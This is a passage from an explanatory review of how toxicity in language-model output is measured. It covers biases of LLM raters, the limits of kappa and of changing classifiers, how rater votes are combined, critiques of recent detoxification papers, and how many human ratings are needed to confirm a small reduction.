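Haiku flagged about three times as many comments as the crowd, but a stricter cutoff removed only part of the gap between their trends. On the sample, Haiku's trend exceeded the crowd's by 1.19 points per level when it chose among four answers. The gap fell to 0.39 when Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and the cutoff was set so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd. Most of this reduction came from changing the question, since the gap was already down to 0.51 when Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings flagged 20% of comments, almost as many as with the four answers. For Sonnet, the stricter cutoff accounted for most of the reduction.

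All seven language models remained biased against "you" at the stricter cutoff. Depending on the model, they were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four such words as one with none. The open models still had smaller gaps from the crowd's trend than the Claude models did, and the gap for one of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, was not significant.

Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself widened the gap by 0.26 points per level. Letting it reason at length before each answer widened the gap by 0.83 points.

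The bias did not appear overall in chatbot dialogues. Yue and Vance used 5,784 adversarial conversations between crowd workers and chatbots, in which human raters had marked each turn as safe or unsafe. Haiku flagged safe turns with a second-person word 0.2 points less often than other safe turns, but it flagged those with three or more such words more often. "You" may be unremarkable in a conversation between two parties, since most safe turns contained it.

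This is encouraging for using Haiku to rate chatbots, but it concerns only one possible bias. In the same dialogues, the share of turns that people rated unsafe rose by 1.02 points per turn, while the share that Haiku flagged as toxic did not rise. Part of the difference comes from the question, because a turn can be unsafe without being toxic, for example if it is sexually explicit. But when Haiku was asked about safety and shown the previous turn, it still found only about half of the rise (0.52 points). People rated 39% of the turns unsafe, so the dialogues are also a poor guide to rating a model whose replies are nearly all harmless.

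### Why a high kappa does not settle a comparison

Researchers usually validate a language model as a rater by measuring how well it agrees with human labels. Yue and Vance give an example of how a comparison can go wrong even when agreement is good. Suppose a thread has levels 0 to 6, with the same number of comments at each level, and 10% of the comments at every level are toxic. A rater finds 80% of the toxic comments at every level. It also flags 5% of the harmless comments at level 0, and one percentage point more at each level after that.

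- At level 0, it flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of comments.
- At level 6, it flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.11 × 90% = 17.9% of comments.

The rater's kappa is 0.58, higher than that of a single human rater in the news comments, yet its ratings show a rise of 0.9 points per level where there is none. A similar false difference could appear when comparing two language models. If 1% of each model's output is toxic, and the rater flags 5% of one model's harmless texts and 8% of the other's, it will flag 5.8% and 8.7% in total. The second model will then look 50% more toxic than the first, although they are equally toxic.

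Kappa depends on how many mistakes a rater makes, not on where they fall, so a rater with a high kappa can still get the trend wrong. A rater that has a kappa of 0.9 and flags as many news comments as the crowd does would mislabel only about 1.4% of the comments. Depending on where these mistakes fell, its trend could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, compared with the crowd's −0.12. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

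Real raters came nowhere near those extremes. In six of the seven sets of text that Yue and Vance analysed, raters with a higher kappa tended to distort the trend less, and none with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed the direction of any trend. But on the news comments, all the language models had a kappa below 0.6, and their kappas were a poor predictor of how much they distorted the trend. With the number of flags held equal, the two Claude models had the highest kappas and the largest distortions. Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings had a kappa of 0.31 and showed toxicity rising by 0.23 points per level. Gemma had a kappa of only 0.26 but showed a fall of 0.22 points, close to the crowd's fall of 0.16 on that sample.

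Haiku also ranked some news sites differently than people did. For 74 pairs of sites, the crowd's labels clearly showed which site had the larger share of toxic comments. When Haiku chose among the four answers, it reversed the order of 16 of those pairs. To avoid such errors, Yue and Vance recommend basing the comparison on human labels for a sample of comments.

### Human ratings with and without context

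The crowd's labels also have a weakness, because the raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. In an earlier project, other researchers had five raters judge some of the same comments with the preceding comment in view. Of 9,903 such replies, these raters called 1.2% toxic, while the original raters called 7.2% toxic.

That is a sixfold drop without any change to the text, as large as the reduction DeepMind reported for its detoxified model on toxic prompts. Some of the drop may be due to differences between raters, since a different group rated the replies each way. The effect of context also depends on the conversation, and in ModelCitizens context didn't change the overall share of toxic posts.

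Context had the opposite effect on Haiku, which flagged 22.4% of all the replies in the news comments when given only the reply and 30.9% when also given the preceding comment. With context, it flagged 30.4% of the 9,903 replies that people had also rated in context. If only 1.2% of those 9,903 replies were toxic, then even if Haiku found every toxic one, 96% of its flags were false positives.

The people who saw the context judged these replies under the same conditions as Haiku, so missing information can't explain their disagreement with Haiku. Rewriting "you" also narrowed the gap less here. Among replies where the reply or the comment before it addressed someone, rewriting the word in both removed only 25% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. Yue and Vance conclude that Haiku reacts to more than the pronoun when it is given an exchange.

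### Disagreement and the cost of a mistake

Scores from a language model can also be badly calibrated. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested an anonymised commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and costs $0.000025 per comment. On a random sample of Civil Comments, when the model gave a comment a score of 0.97, an average of 49% of raters had called it toxic. Recalibrating the model's scores on human labels cut the average error from 0.33 to 0.13. These results are for one cheap model and may not hold for language models in general.

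The full test covered 142,658 comments, with extra ones on which raters had disagreed. The model's confidence in its answer was almost unrelated to how much the raters disagreed (a Spearman correlation of −0.04). It was often confident about sarcastic comments that divided people. Its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, predicted disagreement better. Raters disagreed more when several of those answers were close to 0.5.

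Yadav distinguishes disagreement from decision risk, which is the expected penalty for leaving a comment up or removing it without human review. In the main example, the penalty is 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for having a person decide. Yadav uses the share of raters who object as the probability that a comment is toxic.

- If 50% object, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Human review costs the same, so it saves nothing.
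- If 17% object, leaving the comment up costs about 0.17 × 5 and removing it about 0.83 × 1, or roughly 0.83 either way. Human review saves about 0.33.

With these costs, human review is most valuable for comments that only one reader in six objects to. A moderator would miss these comments by sending only the most disputed ones to human reviewers, or by trusting every low score.

Yadav also compared the cheap model with older classifiers on 435 comments, half of them toxic. Perspective ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the original version of Detoxify, 81% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 79% for the cheap model. Perspective had an advantage because it was trained on Civil Comments. In a separate test with only 56 comments, fourteen leading language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored between 84% and 91%.

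### Thresholds for calling something hateful

A language model may flag more than people do because it has a lower threshold, or because it reads certain texts differently. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separated these explanations for hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity. They used Rasch analysis, which places comments, questions and raters on a common scale. It models the odds that a rater chooses one answer rather than the next milder one:

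log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold of the rater − threshold of the answer

A rater with a high threshold needs a more hateful comment before choosing the harsher answer. Because the formula accounts for the comment and the question, researchers can compare raters who read different comments.

The human scale came from 11,143 people who answered ten questions about a collection of 50,070 comments. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated 70 of these comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. All nine had a lower threshold than the median person. Among 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's (correlation 0.52). Models may therefore over-flag less as they improve, although capability explains only about 27% of the variation in thresholds.

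The models' ratings also varied with the group a comment mentioned. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general thresholds predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. A model could therefore give different ratings to two sets of text that mention different groups, even if people found them equally hateful.

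Putting the most severe questions first made the four least capable models less likely to choose harsher answers. For gpt-oss-120b, a 50% chance of choosing the harsher of two neighbouring answers would fall to about 35%.

Despite these differences, the models ranked comments much as people did. Scores based only on the nine models' ratings of the larger set had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with scores based on human ratings. But that set ranged from supportive comments to calls for violence, and the correlation would probably be lower among texts that are nearly all harmless.

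### Predicting a group's average rating

Language models do better at estimating how a group of people would rate a comment on average. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a balanced set of 120 toxic and non-toxic comments. For each group concerned (women, men or non-binary people), at least 50 members had said whether they personally found a comment toxic. Language models and other people then estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic.

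For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate. For women's ratings, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

This is possible because one person's answer is a poor estimate of a group's average. If half of a group finds a comment toxic, any single yes or no is off by 50 percentage points. A language model gives nearly the same estimate each time, so its error is mostly bias. Amin and colleagues show that the model beats a single direct rating when

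bias² + variance of the model's estimates < variance of opinion within the group

Matching a few raters is still a low standard for measuring small differences in toxicity. If people are evenly split on a text, the average of four yes-or-no answers has a standard error of √(0.25 / 4) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. These random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of texts, but a bias like Haiku's against "you" does not.

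Yue and Vance asked Haiku only for its own judgment, so asking models to estimate a group's opinion might reduce that bias. But letting them reason first could make those estimates worse, just as it increased Haiku's distortion. Amin and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts a model from estimating what people think to applying a general standard of toxicity.

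## What a claim of further toxicity reduction has to show

Suppose a paper reports that a new method has made a language model less toxic, because a classifier flags 1.14% of its outputs, compared with 1.35% before. People will agree that the new model is less toxic only if all of the following are true:

1. The automatic score fell.
2. The classifier wrongly flags harmless text as often for one model as for the other.
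3. The classifier does not miss more toxic text than before.
4. The same version of the classifier scored both models.
5. The difference is larger than chance would produce.
6. The result does not depend on who rates the texts or on how researchers combine the votes.

The scores alone establish only the first. This example and the calculations below without a named source are illustrations, not findings.

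### Errors that differ between models

A classifier's flags consist of the toxic texts it catches and the harmless texts it flags by mistake:

flagged share = c × t + f × (1 − t)

t is the share of outputs that people find toxic, c is the share of those that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Suppose c is 70%, f is 1%, and the new method cuts t from 0.5% to 0.2%.

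- Before: 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.35%
- After: 0.70 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% = 1.14%

Toxicity has fallen by 60%, but the share of text flagged as toxic has fallen by only 15%, because about three quarters of the original flags were false positives and the method did not remove them.

Suppose another method leaves toxicity at 0.5% but lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.3%. The flagged share falls by more than half, to 0.65%, although the model is as toxic as before. The table also includes a case in which toxicity stays the same but the classifier catches less of it. The last column assumes that the classifier is equally likely to flag each continuation.

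| Case | Toxic share | Flagged share | Prompts with a flagged text among 25 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 1.35% | 29% |
| Real reduction, same error rates | 0.2% | 1.14% | 25% |
| No reduction, false positive rate of 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.65% | 15% |
| No reduction, classifier catches only 29% of toxic text | 0.5% | 1.14% | 25% |

A method that removed no toxic text scores best, and the method that did reduce toxicity scores the same as a model whose toxicity has become harder to detect.

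False positive rates could plausibly change this much. In DeepMind's 2021 study, many of the filtered model's flagged outputs contained the word "gay" and some of those were harmless, so a model that avoided the subject would get a lower score. A higher false positive rate could also offset the real reduction. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.21%, the flagged share would stay the same. Good agreement with human labels doesn't rule out either case, as Yue and Vance showed for news comments.

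### How many texts people have to read

Finding toxic text that a classifier missed requires reading low-scoring outputs, but DeepMind's raters read only 105 texts per model version from the lowest score band. Even if they had found no toxic texts in that sample, up to about 3% of the texts in the band could still have been toxic. If 98% of a model's outputs fall in the lowest band, this uncertainty is larger than the 2% that the other bands could contribute if every text in them were toxic.

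In the example, the classifier misses 30% of the toxic text, or 0.15% of all outputs. To have a good chance of noticing that this share has doubled to 0.3%, a researcher needs people to read about 15,700 low-scoring texts from each model.

It takes fewer texts to compare total toxicity. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of randomly chosen outputs per model is roughly

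n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two toxic shares. For 0.5% and 0.2%, this gives about 6,100 outputs per model, of which about 30 would be toxic for one model and 12 for the other. With three raters per text, the comparison requires about 36,600 ratings.

These outputs should also come from different prompts. Continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 continuations of separate prompts. If the correlation within a prompt is 0.1, a study that uses 25 continuations per prompt needs 3.4 times as many texts to be as precise as a study that uses one per prompt.

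### Training and grading with the same classifier

When a classifier has been used to filter a model's training data, its scores alone can't show how toxic the model's output is, because filtering makes both kinds of classifier error harder to see. Toxic documents that the classifier missed stay in the training data, the model learns from them, and the classifier is likely to miss similar text in the output. Harmless documents that it wrongly flagged are removed, so the model writes less text of that kind and the classifier produces fewer false positives. Suppose that 0.5% of a model's outputs are toxic without filtering, including 0.15% that are toxic but missed by the classifier. If filtering prevents 80% of the outputs that the classifier would flag, whether or not they are toxic, and has no effect on the rest, the flagged share falls by 80% but the toxic share falls by only 56%, to 0.22%.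 Even if the flagged share fell to zero, 0.15% of the outputs would still be toxic. The same problem arises when researchers use a classifier to tag training documents as toxic or harmless and train the model to imitate the harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a measuring tool must be independent of what it evaluates, and they call evaluation without that independence circular. Welbl and colleagues say they filtered their training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of their automatic evaluation, so that evaluation was not independent. Their results are informative because they then had people rate the outputs.

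### Classifiers that change between measurements

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%, though its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from about 25,000 to about 5,200.

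Rescoring also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark run at Stanford, was about six months old and listed toxicity results for 37 language models when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs. The share of outputs flagged as toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

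Scores changed less for the least toxic models, led by those of the company Cohere. (All four researchers worked at Cohere or its research lab.) But these models' scores are so close together that tiny changes can reorder them. One Cohere model's share fell from 1.9% to 1.8%, another's rose from 1.7% to 1.8%, and the two swapped places.

The same researchers rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier. Its Expected Maximum Toxicity fell by 29%, from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text had not changed. UDDIA's developers had taken the scores of rival methods from an older paper. Because later versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, this practice tends to make a new method look better than its rivals.

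Many researchers score new continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, which causes a different problem. Nearly half of the prompts labeled "toxic" no longer count as toxic, and they probably draw milder continuations than the rest. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts.

They recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs along with the scores and the scoring date, and rescore all outputs at the same time when comparing methods. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts with each addition, and rescoring every model if the scores for those texts change. None of this will be possible with Perspective after December 2026. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers. They warn that OpenAI's moderation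 tool has the same weakness as Perspective, because the company can change the model behind it without changing the name.

Scores from a new classifier aren't directly comparable with scores from an old one. For *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues looked for an open replacement for Perspective and compared seven candidates on the same texts. Perspective flagged 56% of the texts, and the candidates flagged between 6% and 88%. The one they chose flagged 41% and had a kappa of 0.66 with Perspective. A researcher who switched from Perspective to this classifier between two measurements would see a 26% reduction in flagged texts even if the texts were identical.

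### Combining the raters' votes

The way raters' votes are combined can also change the measured toxicity by more than a small reduction does. Suppose three raters each call 3% of a model's texts toxic, independently of each other. If a text counts as toxic when at least one rater calls it toxic, the toxic share is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. If a majority is required, the share is 0.26%. These shares differ by a factor of 33, while the reduction from 0.5% to 0.2% is a factor of 2.5.

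Complete independence is an extreme case, because raters usually agree about the worst texts. In a more realistic example, 1% of the original model's texts are clearly offensive, and each rater calls such a text toxic 80% of the time. Each rater also calls a random 1% of the other texts toxic. The new model halves the share of clearly offensive texts to 0.5%.

| Rule | Original model | New model | Apparent reduction |
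|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rater objects | 3.9% | 3.5% | 12% |
| Average share of raters who object | 1.8% | 1.4% | 22% |
| Majority objects | 0.93% | 0.48% | 48% |

The majority rule comes closest to the true reduction here because it removes nearly all the random objections. But if those objections came from a minority who recognise an insult that others overlook, the majority rule would remove them too. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the results and report how the conclusion changes under the other rules.

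The choice of rater pool can reverse a result. Suppose the original model writes 20 profane jokes and 20 politely worded stereotypes in every 10,000 texts, and the new model writes 2 jokes and 25 stereotypes. Raters who object only to profanity would find 90% less toxicity, while raters who object only to stereotypes would find 25% more. Actual pools differ less sharply, but studies of raters' beliefs and identities have found differences in how they judge both profanity and stereotypes.

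The instructions given to raters also affect how much text they label toxic. DeepMind let raters answer "not sure" when in doubt. Wang and colleagues, in the study of their detoxification method *CausalDetox*, told raters to lean towards "toxic" if a reasonable reader would find the text offensive. The shares of text rated toxic in the two studies are therefore not comparable.

### Two detoxification papers from April 2026

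*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes toxicity from the training text instead of changing the model's behaviour later. A language model rewrites each toxic text several times while avoiding words that a second model, trained on toxic text, would favour. The researchers then keep the version that best combines a low Detoxify score with a meaning close to the original. They train four older models on the rewritten text and use Detoxify to score 25 continuations of each ToxiGen prompt.

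Shao and colleagues report in their abstract that Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The 0.42 is the score of the two best rival methods, and the original model scored 0.54. They report no human toxicity ratings with these results, and they list the lack of more systematic human evaluation among the study's limitations.

Using Detoxify for both selection and grading doesn't seem to explain the drop, although it looks like the circular evaluation that Hartmann and colleagues describe. In a test of the method's separate parts, Probability of Toxicity was 0.26 without the selection step and 0.28 with it. Most of the reduction came from avoiding the words that the toxic model favoured.

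Repetition is a more serious concern. The trained model's continuations were much less varied, as the proportion of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22. If a model writes nearly the same thing 25 times, it has fewer chances to produce a toxic text, so Probability of Toxicity falls even if the average text is just as toxic. Repetition could explain the whole drop from 0.54 to 0.18 only if the 25 continuations were no more varied than about six independent ones, assuming that all prompts are equally risky. That much repetition seems unlikely, so some of the reduction is probably real, but only human ratings could show how much.

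In *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues claim a toxicity reduction "up to 5.34%" greater than that of the method they build on. The figure comes from one model on one dataset, where the average Detoxify score was 0.4345 with the earlier method and 0.3811 with theirs. The difference is 5.34 percentage points, which makes the new score 12% lower than the earlier one.

The human evaluation, with two raters and 60 prompts, is too small to confirm an advantage of that size. The average toxicity rating was 0.203 for the older method and 0.184 for the new one, a difference of about two ratings out of 120. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 6,800 outputs per method, and confirming the improvement over the original model would take about 830 per version.

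Both raters helped write the paper. The rating was blind, but the instructions may have given hints about which texts came from the new method. The two examples of harmless text in the instructions closely resemble the new method's outputs shown in the paper, and the two toxic examples resemble outputs of the original model.

*CausalDetox* also shows that a toxicity score near zero can come from broken text. At the strongest setting, Llama 3 8B's average toxicity score on one dataset fell from 0.475 to 0.011, but its fluency, which a language model rated from 0 to 2, fell from 1.47 to 0.45. Wang and colleagues recommend milder settings, which hardly change fluency but leave the toxicity score well above zero.

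### Human comparisons in *Whispering Experts*

The human evidence is stronger for AURA, the method in *Whispering Experts*. In paired comparisons, half of them based on toxic prompts, people found the treated text less toxic in 35% of pairs on average and the untreated text less toxic in 14%. The table compares the human results for each model with the automatic scores (Probability of Toxicity).

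| Model | Automatic score before | Automatic score after | Reduction | Treated text less toxic | Untreated text less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 24% | 28% | 23% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 38% | 34% | 15% |
| MPT 30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 39% | 31% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 42% | 37% | 10% |
| MPT 7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 44% | 36% | 12% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 53% | 44% | 10% |
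| Mistral 7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 54% | 37% | 12% |

People tended to prefer the treated text more strongly where the automatic score fell further. The Spearman correlation between the reduction and the gap in the last two columns is 0.79, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. This is good evidence that the scores reflected something people noticed. The classifier wasn't fully independent of AURA, since its training data included the comments AURA uses to find the neurons most active on toxic text, but the human ratings don't have that problem.

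The paper's figures suggest that a loss of coherence does not explain why the treated text seemed less toxic. Among pairs that people found equally coherent, the treated text was less toxic in 35% and more toxic in only 6%.

AURA's comparisons don't show how much toxic text remains, because they also count preferences between two harmless texts. Its automatic scores after treatment, between 0.17 and 0.29, are far above the 0.01 that DeepMind's most heavily filtered models reached on non-toxic prompts. AURA's results therefore support a claim of a large reduction from a high level, but they can't be used to judge whether a further reduction near zero would be real.

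### What better evidence costs

Several study designs would give better evidence of a small reduction. The table shows roughly how many texts people would have to read per model to detect a reduction from 0.5% to 0.2%, assuming the error rates from the first example (70% of toxic text caught, 1% of harmless text flagged).

| Design | Texts per model |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 6,100 |
| Sample weighted by score, best allocation | 2,400 |
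| Sample weighted by score, 35% of it unflagged | 5,200 |
| Correction of classifier labels, full weight on each flag | 19,100 |
| Correction of classifier labels, best weight on each flag | 5,200 |
| Both models on the same prompts | 2,600 to 6,100 |

Weighted sampling, which DeepMind used to oversample high-scoring texts, requires the fewest texts. In this example, only about 13% of the sample should be flagged texts, because unflagged texts, though less likely to be toxic, are so numerous that they cause most of the uncertainty. DeepMind took 35% of its sample from the lowest band, which was sensible for comparing bands. But when only 35% of the sample is unflagged, estimating total toxicity takes almost as many texts as it would with a random sample.

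Another option is to have the classifier label a very large set of outputs, have people label a random sample of them, and use the average difference between the two labels to correct the classifier's figure. This removes the bias that different error rates cause. But when most flags are false positives, the correction is so uncertain that the method needs three times as many human labels as ignoring the classifier. Counting each flag as only a fraction of a toxic text solves this problem, but then the classifier reduces the human labeling needed by only 15%. The method is more useful when the classifier makes few mistakes or toxic text is common.

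A researcher who knows only the limits of a classifier's error rates can still calculate a range for the true toxic share. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that if the classifier catches at least a share a of toxic texts and passes at least a share b of harmless ones, then

(q + b − 1) / b ≤ t ≤ q / a

where q is the flagged share and t is the true toxic share. With a at 70% and b at 99%, the original model's toxic share is between 0.35% and 1.9%, and the new model's is between 0.14% and 1.6%. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the scores don't establish any reduction. If the classifier flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts and the researcher knew this, the ranges would be 0.35% to 0.64% and 0.14% to 0.34%, which just fail to overlap. But even if people found no false positives at all, they would have to check about 3,000 harmless texts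 from each model to establish that limit.

These ranges can be wide even when toxic text is common. Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. Using GPT-4's labels, they estimated that the toxic share was between 50% and 71%, or between 47% and 74% after allowing for uncertainty about its error rates. Adding two other language models did not narrow the range. Adding models helps only if researchers know something about their error rates, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

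Giving both models the same prompts can remove some of the chance variation from the comparison. It removes the most when the new model writes toxic text only on prompts where the original model also does, and none when the two models' toxic outputs are unrelated. Raters should judge whether each text is toxic as well as which one is worse, so that preferences between two harmless texts don't count as reductions in toxicity.

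Reporting results by rater group doubles the number of ratings if two groups rate every text. To detect a gap between the groups' results as large as the reduction itself, researchers also need each group to read about twice as many texts. A first step that needs no extra ratings is to publish all the votes instead of only the majority label. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,553 Instagram comments that most raters considered cyberbullying, and all five raters chose the same severity level for just 4.1% of them. Two models could predict the majority label with similar accuracy and still differ greatly in how well they predicted the spread of votes.

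Bisharat and colleagues found that adjusting a model's probabilities after training gave most of the benefit of retraining it on the full spread of votes. In a separate dataset on irony, models that predicted the spread matched both men's and women's judgments better than models that predicted the majority label. The gap between the two groups remained, because a single prediction per text can't represent two groups that disagree. To show whether both groups see a reduction in toxicity, a study therefore still has to report their ratings separately.

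### Automatic scores and large differences

Automatic scores are still useful. Welbl and colleagues describe them as a cheap first indication of toxicity, and in their study average human ratings fell along with average scores. The table shows why the scores work better for large differences. In each row, the new method halves the toxic share, and the classifier again catches 70% of toxic text and flags 1% of harmless text.

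| True toxic share | Flagged share | Apparent reduction | Random outputs people must read per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 28.6% to 14.8% | 48% | 80 |
| 10% to 5% | 7.9% to 4.5% | 44% | 430 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 1.7% to 1.3% | 20% | 4,700 |
| 0.5% to 0.25% | 1.3% to 1.2% | 13% | 9,400 |

When 40% of outputs are toxic, a drop in the classifier's false positive rate from 1% to 0.3%, with no real reduction in toxicity, lowers the flagged share only from 28.6% to 28.2%. When 0.5% are toxic, the same drop cuts the flagged share in half. Confirming a result with human raters also costs about 120 times as much in the last row as in the first.

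A developer with twenty versions of a method can score them all automatically and discard those that are clearly worse. If the remaining versions all score close to zero, the scores can't reliably show which one is least toxic. People then have to read the outputs, including many that the classifier rated non-toxic.
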